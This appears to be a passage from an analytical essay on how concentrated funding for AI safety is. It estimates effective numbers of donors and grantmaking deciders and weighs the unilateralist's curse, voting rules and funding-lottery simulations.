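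Some money appears in two rows. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot makes its own grants. Zhang's fund paid out $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025, nearly 30% of the money Manifund moved that year. Zhang chose those grants, so the second row adds no new decider for that money.

The totals leave out some other money. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, has no row, though it made $7.08 million in grants in 2025, more than Manifund did. Adding these grants and a guess of $20 million for Astralis would raise the 2025 effective number to 2.0. Foundations outside the field also give a little. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants, totaling $450,000, for international dialogues between scientists on AI risk.

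The Alignment Project is a larger omission. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created this research fund, and its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and Zhang's fund. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the total at over £27 million, or $34 million, and reports OpenAI's assurance that its contribution does not influence which projects the institute selects. Here too, many donors fund one decider. If the project spent everything in 2026, including it would raise that year's figure to 3.1.

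Each of these errors is small, and they partly cancel out, because missing small funders make the field look more concentrated than it is and missing Coefficient grants make it look less so. For the 2025 figure to reach 3, Manifund would have to have missed about $155 million, all of it from small funders, which seems very unlikely. A plain count of funders depends far more on what the compiler includes. Trace lists more than 800, but it goes back to 2007 and includes some that support other causes.

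### Organisations or people

These figures count Coefficient as one decider. Dozens of people work on its AI teams, and the 2025 figure would be very different if 30 of them had each independently decided an equal share of the $409 million.

320,582 / (409² / 30 + 6,087) ≈ 27

The 6,087 is the sum of the other seven funders' squared amounts. If all 43 people now on Coefficient's AI teams counted separately, the answer would be 32. But dividing up only Coefficient would be inconsistent. If 30 people at Coefficient, Longview's six grantmakers and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve evaluators all counted separately, the answer would be about 43.

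A team is a possible middle unit. Coefficient Giving gave $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025, and the GCR Opportunities Fund gave $85 million. If these two amounts came from separate budgets, about $167 million was left for governance and everything else. Treating the three portions as having separate deciders gives about 4.9 effective deciders.

The choice matters so much because Coefficient's grantmakers make some decisions of their own but also need a colleague's approval and follow a shared strategy. Suppose this strategy determines where a fraction c of Coefficient's money goes, and 30 grantmakers each decide where an equal share of the rest goes. Coefficient's part of the denominator is then 409² × (c² + (1 − c)² / 30).

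| Share of Coefficient's money that shared strategy settles | Effective deciders across the field, 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 27 |
| 25% | 16 |
| 50% | 6.5 |
| 75% | 3.2 |
| All | 1.8 |

When strategy determines where half of the money goes, hiring more grantmakers barely changes the result. Increasing their number from 30 to 43 would raise the figure from 6.5 to 6.6.

Nobody has measured c, and it probably varies from one decision to another. The staff's change of view about technical safety research in early 2025 affected a whole area at once, but one or two people probably decided which of two interpretability groups got a larger grant.

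Counting deciders by organisation is better for applicants, because they rarely get a second hearing within Coefficient. It is also the right way to count when working out what would happen if a funder changed its strategy or closed.

Counting people is better for questions about finding projects, because forty grantmakers meet more researchers than four do, and one of them may champion somebody none of the others has heard of. It is also better for questions about workload, where Julian Hazell's rough estimate of 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers is more useful than any effective number.

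Counting by donor or by decider doesn't measure the value of timing. The $143,000 that four Manifund regrantors gave to start Timaeus would be about 0.03% of the field's 2025 giving, so counting the regrantors as one decider or four would barely change the calculation.

### Bounds for the donors

The available evidence supports only a range for the number of donors. Assuming Good Ventures supplied all of Coefficient's $409 million in 2025, that number is lowest if each of the other seven funders had a single donor, and highest if each had countless tiny ones.

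Lowest: 320,582 / (409² + 6,087) ≈ 1.8

Highest: 320,582 / 409² ≈ 1.9

This also assumes that nobody gave through two funders. Any such overlap would lower the result a little. The range is narrow because Good Ventures' share is 72%. It is close to the 1.8 deciding organisations because one donor gave the $409 million and one staff decided where it went.

Advised donors separate the two counts. Suppose that small outside donors supplied part of Coefficient's money and followed its recommendations.

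| Outside donors' part of Coefficient's $409 million | Effective donors | Effective deciding organisations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.8–1.9 | 1.8 |
| $30 million | 2.1–2.2 | 1.8 |
| $100 million | 3.2–3.4 | 1.8 |

The last row is possible but unlikely, because it would require about two-thirds or more of the outside money that went to causes other than global health in 2024 and 2025 combined. The effective number of donors also depends on how the outside money is divided. If a single donor had given the $100 million, it would have been about 2.9 to 3.0.

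Figures for Good Ventures' giving differ too much to infer how much outside donors gave to one cause. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Tuna and Moskovitz gave more than $600 million across all causes in fiscal 2025. Subtracting outside donors' $200 million from the $1 billion that Coefficient directed in 2025 suggests about $800 million. Different accounting years, or the delay between a commitment and a payment, could easily explain the gap.

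We can't assume that each donor gives through only one funder in 2026, because Moskovitz gives through more than one. If Good Ventures supplies Coefficient's full $1 billion, his $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is additional, and he gave Lightcone Commons the $5 million he planned, then he and Tuna supply $1,034 million. The effective number of donors is then 2.9 to 3.0, no higher than the number of deciding organisations.

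With his gift, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round had two donors who gave almost equal amounts. His money still came from the field's largest donor, but evaluators outside Coefficient's staff chose the grants. A gift can therefore make one fund's donors more varied without doing the same for the field.

Outside donors could have the opposite effect. If small donors supplied $200 million of Coefficient's $1 billion and followed its staff's recommendations, the effective number of donors in 2026 would rise to between 4.2 and 4.5, while the effective number of deciding organisations would stay at 3.0.

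Even donors with no connection to each other may lose much of their wealth at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of their wealth tied to AI. A commenter on his questions passed on an AI model's estimate of a 10% chance that the leading AI companies lose most of their value within two years. Moskovitz's direct exposure looked modest at the end of 2025, when Forbes India valued the Anthropic stake he holds with his wife at about $500 million, a small part of their fortune. But Anthropic's value has risen sharply since then, and its employees and the OpenAI Foundation are even more exposed. An effective number of three donors offers much less security if one crash could hurt all three.

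### The disclosures that would settle the numbers

Funders could provide most of the information needed for the donor count without naming any donors. A fund whose three donors supply 50%, 30% and 20% of its money would only have to publish its total and the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.38. Multiplying that sum by the square of the fund's total gives the amount the fund adds to the field-wide denominator.

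This would count a donor who uses several funds as several donors. If someone gives a to one fund and b to another, adding the funds' figures counts a² + b² instead of (a + b)², so the denominator is too small by 2ab. The error is negligible for small donors, but for Moskovitz's $1 billion and $29 million it is 58,000 (in millions of dollars squared), more than the 40,000 that Longview's expected giving contributes to the 2026 calculation. A trusted outsider, such as an auditor, could compare the largest donors' names privately and publish only the corrected result.

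To count deciders properly, outsiders would need to know who recommended each grant. Manifund already publishes this for its regrantors. Its page for a feature film about humanity gradually losing control to AI shows that Gavin Leech gave $97,000 and Austin Chen gave $3,000, and includes each man's reasons. Coefficient names the people behind some large grants. If it named them for every grant, and named the second approver too, readers could see whether a few senior people were approving most of the money.

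The most useful missing information is about the advice donors receive. An adviser could report how many donors it advised on AI safety, how much they gave, how much of that went to grants it recommended, and how often donors turned down a recommendation. This would show whether new donors were making their own judgments or following the same advice. Coefficient and Longview could also publish the total value of the grants they both recommended, which would help show how independently they make decisions.

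Timing also affects the count. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025), which compiles grants by funders linked to effective altruism, found the 2025 figures too noisy to interpret because they depended on when each funder published its grants. If all funders reported commitments and payments separately, a grant promised in December and paid over three years would no longer distort the comparison.

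Some donors will refuse even anonymous reporting, and American law often lets them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and doesn't have to name its donors, passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to political committees. One person who gave openly to one of the committees told Transformer that the arrangement seemed "pretty standard". A private philanthropist who pays for less contentious work has even less reason to name herself, but her adviser could still report her share as a number.

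## Which concentration does more to narrow the field

In 2025, the field had the equivalent of about 1.8 donors and 1.8 deciding organisations, so the totals can't show which kind of concentration does more harm. Good Ventures provides money and Coefficient Giving provides staff, and the two work so closely that a group they don't fund often can't tell which one turned it down. It is easier to separate the two kinds of concentration by following a single project and asking who could stop it.

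### Who can stop a project

People who judge projects reject some good ones and accept some bad ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how the arrangement of deciders affects both kinds of error. In a "polyarchy", any of several deciders can approve a project alone. In a "hierarchy", a project needs approval from each decider in turn.

Suppose each decider has a 20% chance of backing a good but unusual project. If five deciders judge it independently and any of them can fund it, its chance of being funded rises from 20% to about 67%.

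Chance that at least one of five funds it = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If five donors all follow one adviser, the project's chance of funding falls back to 20%, because only one person is judging it. If the project needed approval from all five deciders, its chance would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

A grant needs both a decider who likes the project and a donor willing to pay for it, so the two probabilities multiply. The table compares two invented projects. The first is an unusual research agenda, which each decider has a 0.2 probability of backing and each donor has a 0.95 probability of being willing to pay for. The second is a strong but controversial policy group, for which the probabilities are 0.9 for each decider and 0.2 for each donor.

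| Arrangement | Unusual research agenda | Controversial policy group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One donor, one decider | 19% | 18% |
| One donor, five deciders | 64% | 20% |
| Five donors, one shared adviser | 20% | 61% |
| Five donors, each with a separate decider | 65% | 63% |

Adding deciders more than triples the research agenda's chances but hardly helps the policy group, because extra deciders make no difference if the only donor has ruled out the group's whole area. Adding donors helps the policy group much more than the research agenda.

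### What one staff misses and what one donor refuses

The first reason to worry about deciders is their blind spots. Coefficient, for example, has admitted being slow to expand its technical safety grants. A dominant grantmaking staff also affects what people propose. Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, says he has been in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. An idea dropped at such a meeting never appears in any list of rejected applications.

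Donors can narrow the field in ways that a better proposal can't fix. They can leave a whole area, as Good Ventures did, or stop giving altogether, as FTX did. Policy groups also need donors whose names won't discredit them.

Sometimes both kinds of concentration affect the same decision. In 2025, Open Philanthropy turned down the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. In an email that the centre's director, Jason Green-Lowe, later published, Open Philanthropy said it doubted the centre's political skills and its lobbying record. Those doubts were the staff's judgement, but Open Philanthropy also said the staff had set an especially high bar for lobbying groups because money for them was scarce. It said this was because such groups are more sensitive and get less favourable tax treatment. If more donors had been willing to fund lobbying, the staff might have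 set a lower bar, although they would still have had their doubts.

Hazell (2026), a former grantmaker at Coefficient, writes in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that a funder's firm preferences sometimes prevent staff from making grants they believe in. This wasn't a huge issue for him, though he knows others who had much more trouble with it. But he regularly saw the shortage of grantmakers hold up promising proposals. He worked on AI governance, where donors' political limits should matter most, so his experience is useful evidence that the shortage of staff was a more common obstacle than donors' preferences.

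He may have underestimated the donor's effect, however, since grantmakers won't remember turning down projects they knew not to look for.

Decision concentration probably excludes more projects overall than donor concentration, especially in technical research, where donors seldom have strong objections. Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024 affected less than 5% of its annual giving, while staff judgement and time affect every application. Donor concentration matters more in areas that a dominant donor refuses to support, because it can exclude nearly everyone at once. Conservative policy groups and research on digital minds were in that position in 2024.

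### Deciders with the same background

Adding deciders helps less if they all think alike. Green-Lowe believes such uniformity is a serious problem in AI safety. In mid-2025, he looked up the grantmaking staff of Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund to find out why US AI governance had, by his estimate, three researchers for every advocate.

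He used LinkedIn profiles and the funders' websites. To count as an expert in political advocacy, a person needed several years of full-time work in politics or government, including some experience of trying to persuade others to adopt a political position. Research at a think tank didn't count.

| Background | People | Counted as advocacy experts | Counted as researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
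| Definite advocacy expertise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close calls | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minor political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly academic-style research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

There were therefore 3.8 researchers for each advocacy expert. Green-Lowe also found nobody on the AI teams who had been a grantmaker at a foundation outside the effective altruism movement.

The exact ratio depends heavily on how the close calls are weighted. It would be 2.2 if all five counted as advocacy experts and 8.6 if they all counted as researchers. Some of the close calls were jobs that Longview had not yet filled, and the research category included recent graduates with little experience of any kind. The census also left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous evaluators and gave a junior employee the same weight as someone who directed $50 million.

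Green-Lowe also had a personal stake in the result, since these funders had turned down his organisation, which then ran out of money and closed. His data support the claim that few grantmakers had worked in politics, because researchers outnumber advocacy experts under any reasonable weighting. They give much less support to his explanation of why funders preferred research. A field that began with researchers would naturally recruit grantmakers from among them, even if those grantmakers judged advocacy fairly. Some of the staff may have changed since then. Open Philanthropy had hired an experienced governance specialist two months earlier, and Green-Lowe considered her a genuine political expert.

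All five funders rejected the Center for AI Policy, which he could cite as evidence, but if each had independently had an 80% chance of rejecting it, all five would have done so 33% of the time. Their responses also differed. Longview said it had more promising opportunities than its donors could fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection. One evaluator at the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted relying mainly on what people in Washington said. That response is the most worrying, because other funders may have asked the same people, and then their decisions would not have been independent.

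To estimate the effect of a shared outlook, we can change the earlier example so that the five deciders reach the same verdict a fraction c of the time and judge independently otherwise.

Chance of funding = c × 20% + (1 − c) × 67%

If c is 0.5, the unusual project has a 44% chance, more than twice what it would have with a single decider. Even if c is 0.9, it has a 25% chance. The number of deciders therefore matters unless they almost always agree.

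A shared background may do more harm by making every decider less likely to recognise a certain kind of project. If one decider had a 2% chance of backing such a project, adding four independent deciders with the same 2% chance would raise its odds of being funded to about 10%. Adding just one person with different experience and a 30% chance of backing it would raise them to about 31%.

People who move between funders, as Nick Beckstead did from Open Philanthropy to the FTX Future Fund and Julian Hazell did from Coefficient to Astralis, can also bring their old funder's assumptions with them.

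But people from the same community don't all choose the same projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Main and Freedom tracks overlapped by only about a third in 2025, and Beckstead's regrantors favoured AI much more than his staff did. The number of deciders therefore seems to matter even when they share the same training, at least for choices between organisations. It may matter less for choices between whole kinds of work, such as lobbying and research.

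Applicants can share an outlook as well. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem, where they escaped academia's baggage but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. If most proposals come from people inside that ecosystem, adding deciders will give those proposals more chances but won't bring in outsiders who never apply. Someone has to look outside the field to find them.

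Green-Lowe proposes hiring at least ten people with political experience and ten from mainstream foundations, and publishing scoring criteria. The criteria would help applicants and expose some of the staff's biases. But if all the funders adopted the same criteria, they might reject the same projects, so it would be better for each funder to publish its own.

### When one supporter is too few

Having more deciders raises the chance of funding for harmful projects as well as unusual ones. If each of five deciders independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

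Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe this as a problem for any group whose members can each act alone. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a couple of dozen in 1859 and thought they could do little harm. The problem can arise even when nobody in the group is selfish or biased, because the person who acts is the one who has most overestimated the benefits.

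In their model, each person estimates a project's value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

This argument supports concentrating decisions but not money. Five donors who follow one adviser back the harmful project 5% of the time, the same as one donor with that adviser.

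For most AI safety grants, the danger is limited. If a funder supports a useless interpretability project, it wastes its own money and some researchers' time. The curse matters more when one grant can damage everyone else's work, for instance by turning a political party against AI regulation or spreading a dangerous technique.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Deciders can share their evidence and reasoning before they act. If they can't talk, each can demand a larger expected benefit by asking what the project would be worth if everyone else thought it was a bad idea. In one version of the model, a person acting alone should go ahead if the estimated value is above zero, but two people should each require 0.54 and four should each require 1. Deciders can also follow an existing rule or hold a majority vote, and accept the result even if they still disagree.

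A majority vote would stop most harmful grants, but also most unusual ones. The table applies different voting rules to the two examples.

| Rule | Good but unusual project | Harmful project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One decider | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 67% | 23% |
| At least two of five | 26% | 2.3% |
| At least three of five | 6% | 0.1% |

Sah and Stiglitz (1988) study this trade-off in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, including how much agreement a committee should require and when further evaluation is no longer worthwhile. With these numbers, requiring two supporters out of five funds more of the good projects and fewer of the harmful ones than relying on one decider. But five people have to look at each application, and small grants may not justify the time.

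Funders could therefore let any one person approve an ordinary research grant, but require a second supporter from another organisation when somebody identifies a serious risk to others. They would have to agree in advance on what counts as a serious risk. Otherwise, anyone who disliked a project could use the rule to delay it.

The curse can also work in reverse. If any of five people can block a grant, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a good one, a good grant will be blocked 23% of the time. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an applicant can win over an evaluator and still lose the grant because of the donor or the company that runs the fund. Having many people who can recommend a grant is much less useful if several others can block it.

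Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their principle, because mavericks and whistleblowers have brought about a lot of progress by defying their peers. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly corrected for this. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* starts from their concession to defend acting alone. How much weight the curse deserves in AI safety depends on whether funders are currently too bold or too cautious. They are probably too cautious about unfamiliar research, but have more reason to be cautious about politics.

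### Two Coefficient Givings or one twice as big

In July 2026, Lewars asked whether the world would be better off with one Coefficient Giving at twice its present size or two at its present size, and said he preferred two. He compared the current situation to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. To test whether a funder is too dominant, he proposed asking whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if the main funder stopped funding it.

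This test shows whether grantees depend on a single funder, which the effective number does not measure. A field might have three large funders, and so an effective number of three deciders, even if each funder were the only possible supporter of a third of the grantees.

If Coefficient doubled its expected 2026 giving to $2 billion and nothing else changed, the effective number of deciding organisations would fall from 3.0 to 2.0. If a second organisation gave the extra $1 billion instead, the effective number would rise to 3.8.

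Most of Lewars's complaints about a dominant funder are about its staff. One programme officer can almost decide whether a grantee survives. Colleagues in one organisation are less likely to correct each other's mistakes than the same people in separate organisations. A staff used to assessing $100 million grants is unlikely to be good at assessing $100,000 ones too. The staff's priorities also influence which causes and organisations everyone else considers. Only his worry about a "single point of failure" clearly concerns the donor too, since the donor's financial losses could hurt grantees as much as a staff scandal could.

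His thought experiment doesn't specify who would pay for the second Coefficient. If Good Ventures did, grantees would get a second opinion but would still depend on Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune and the limits they set on its use. If another donor did, the field would gain both a second opinion and a second source of money. Lewars hopes for this, and wants people made rich by AI companies to fund counterweights from a windfall he puts at more than $37 billion.

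He also doubts that the existing organisations could spend so much. In 2025, Coefficient directed over $1 billion, and GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, directed $418 million. Lewars is sceptical that any large organisation can more than double its grants in a year, which would limit the two to about $2.8 billion the year after. Any further money might go unspent for years. A new organisation would also need time to grow, so this is a reason to expand existing mid-sized funders, as he recommends.

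Lewars has an interest in the outcome because he runs Ultra Philanthropy, a firm that advises donors, and a global health fund that gives about $3 million a year and could use far more. He tells readers to discount his argument accordingly and sets out several objections to it.

A new funder might poach experienced grantmakers from existing ones. Lewars accepts that this would be messy and might start a "talent war". This is a serious problem for AI safety because the field has so few grantmakers. If ten moved from Coefficient to a new foundation, applicants would have a second funder to consider their proposals, but grantmakers would have no more time in total to review them.

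New organisations might also hire people with the same views. Lewars answers that there are plenty of capable people outside effective altruism, including about 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. That is a good answer for global health, but few aid workers could assess an interpretability proposal, so AI safety funders would do better to look for outsiders in universities, security agencies and politics.

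The new staff would probably make worse grants at first. In its appeal for new staff, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient says it has more experience of AI safety grantmaking than anyone else. Lewars concedes the short-term loss but thinks the long-term gains are worth it.

We can estimate how large the gains would have to be. Suppose the new staff's ordinary grants do 20% less good per dollar than Coefficient's, but they put a fraction f of their money into projects that Coefficient can't or won't fund, which do m times as much good. The new organisation does at least as well overall if this condition holds:

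0.8 × (1 − f) + m × f ≥ 1

The new staff need to put about 17% of their money into such projects if m is 2, and about 5% if m is 5, which are the two ends of the range that Coefficient claims for outside donors' grants. They could therefore be noticeably worse at ordinary grants and still be worth having, as long as they found some of the projects that Coefficient leaves out instead of just copying its choices.

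Two funders can both give a large sum to the same group because neither knows the other's plans. They can avoid most of this duplication by telling each other about pending grants, but each exchange also makes it easier for them to copy each other.

Lewars takes the danger of harmful grants most seriously. He replies that there would probably be fewer than fifteen comparable funders, and that a handful who compared notes would hardly be acting alone. The small number isn't reassuring by itself, because if fifteen funders each had an independent 5% chance of backing a harmful project, there would be a 54% chance that at least one did. Comparing notes is the stronger part of his answer, but only if the most enthusiastic funder is willing to listen.

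A lone funder's own staff can object to its mistakes, so he goes too far when he says it can never be talked out of one. But its colleagues and grantees have more to lose by criticising it than an equally rich funder would.

Lewars also discusses Warren Buffett, who in 2006 pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of setting up a comparable foundation of his own. Lewars thinks he missed a chance to create a second large decider, since Bill Gates could have funded the existing foundation's work himself. Many people, however, praised Buffett for putting results before his ego. Buffett later left the Gates Foundation out of his estate plans. Donors from Anthropic face a similar choice, although few of them could afford a foundation of that size.

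### Evidence from science funding

No experiment in AI safety compares one decider with several, but philosophers of science have simulated how funding rules affect research. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin represents a research topic as a landscape. Each point is a possible project, nearby points are similar projects, and height shows how much a project would contribute if completed. Scientists work on a project for two to seven years, then try to move to the best neighbouring one. To continue, they need another grant, and they compete for it with newcomers who start at random points.

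A central funder chooses who continues. Under the rule that represents peer review, it considers only familiar projects, meaning those close to ones already tried, and picks the best. Under a lottery, it chooses at random. Under a third rule, "triage", it gives half the grants to the best familiar projects and the rest at random to unfamiliar ones.

Each simulation covered 50 years, and Avin averaged five runs for each rule. About 20% of applicants got funding. On large landscapes, with at least 10,000 possible projects, the lottery and triage produced more valuable research than peer review. Reviewers kept choosing projects near earlier successes, where those successes had already used up some of the value, while random grants brought people to unexplored areas.

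The result depends on how far beyond past work reviewers can see. In the main simulations, they could judge projects up to two steps away. When Avin extended this to four or five steps, peer review improved, but triage still did better. Real reviewers do seem short-sighted. He cites Boudreau and colleagues, who found that scores were highest for proposals in which about half the key terms were new and fell sharply once more than 70% were.

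A single funder can support a wide range of AI safety work if its rules allow it. Coefficient could screen applications to one of its open calls for quality and possible harm, then award some of the grants by lottery. This would widen the range of work that Good Ventures' money supports without a new donor or a new staff. The Health Research Council in New Zealand has piloted this kind of lottery.

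The comparison has limits, however. The model has only one funder, so it can't show whether five would do better. In the model, every project succeeds and none does harm, which removes the main danger of choosing at random. Its scientists are all equally able and its funder just waits for applications, while AI safety grantmakers spend much of their time judging people and recruiting founders.

The simulation may overstate the value of expert judgement because its reviewers know exactly how valuable familiar projects are. In AI governance, even experts often can't tell whether a finished project reduced the risk of a catastrophe, so they learn less from past grants. That strengthens the case for funding a wider range of projects, though not necessarily by lottery, since independent grantmakers can also explore different areas and still turn down projects that look dangerous.

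Another simulation gives a reason to care about donors even when researchers are diverse. In the model by Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, an industry funder can push scientists towards the wrong conclusion by choosing which of them to support. This is easier when the scientists are more diverse, because the funder is more likely to find some whose work suits the industry. Adding a funder that gives money at random counteracts the effect.

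Independent grantmakers could fail in a similar way if their donors all held shares in AI companies. The donors could give bigger budgets to grantmakers who sincerely believed the companies were safe than to those who didn't. The model is much simpler than any real field, but hiring more grantmakers wouldn't remove this conflict of interest if the same donors set their budgets.
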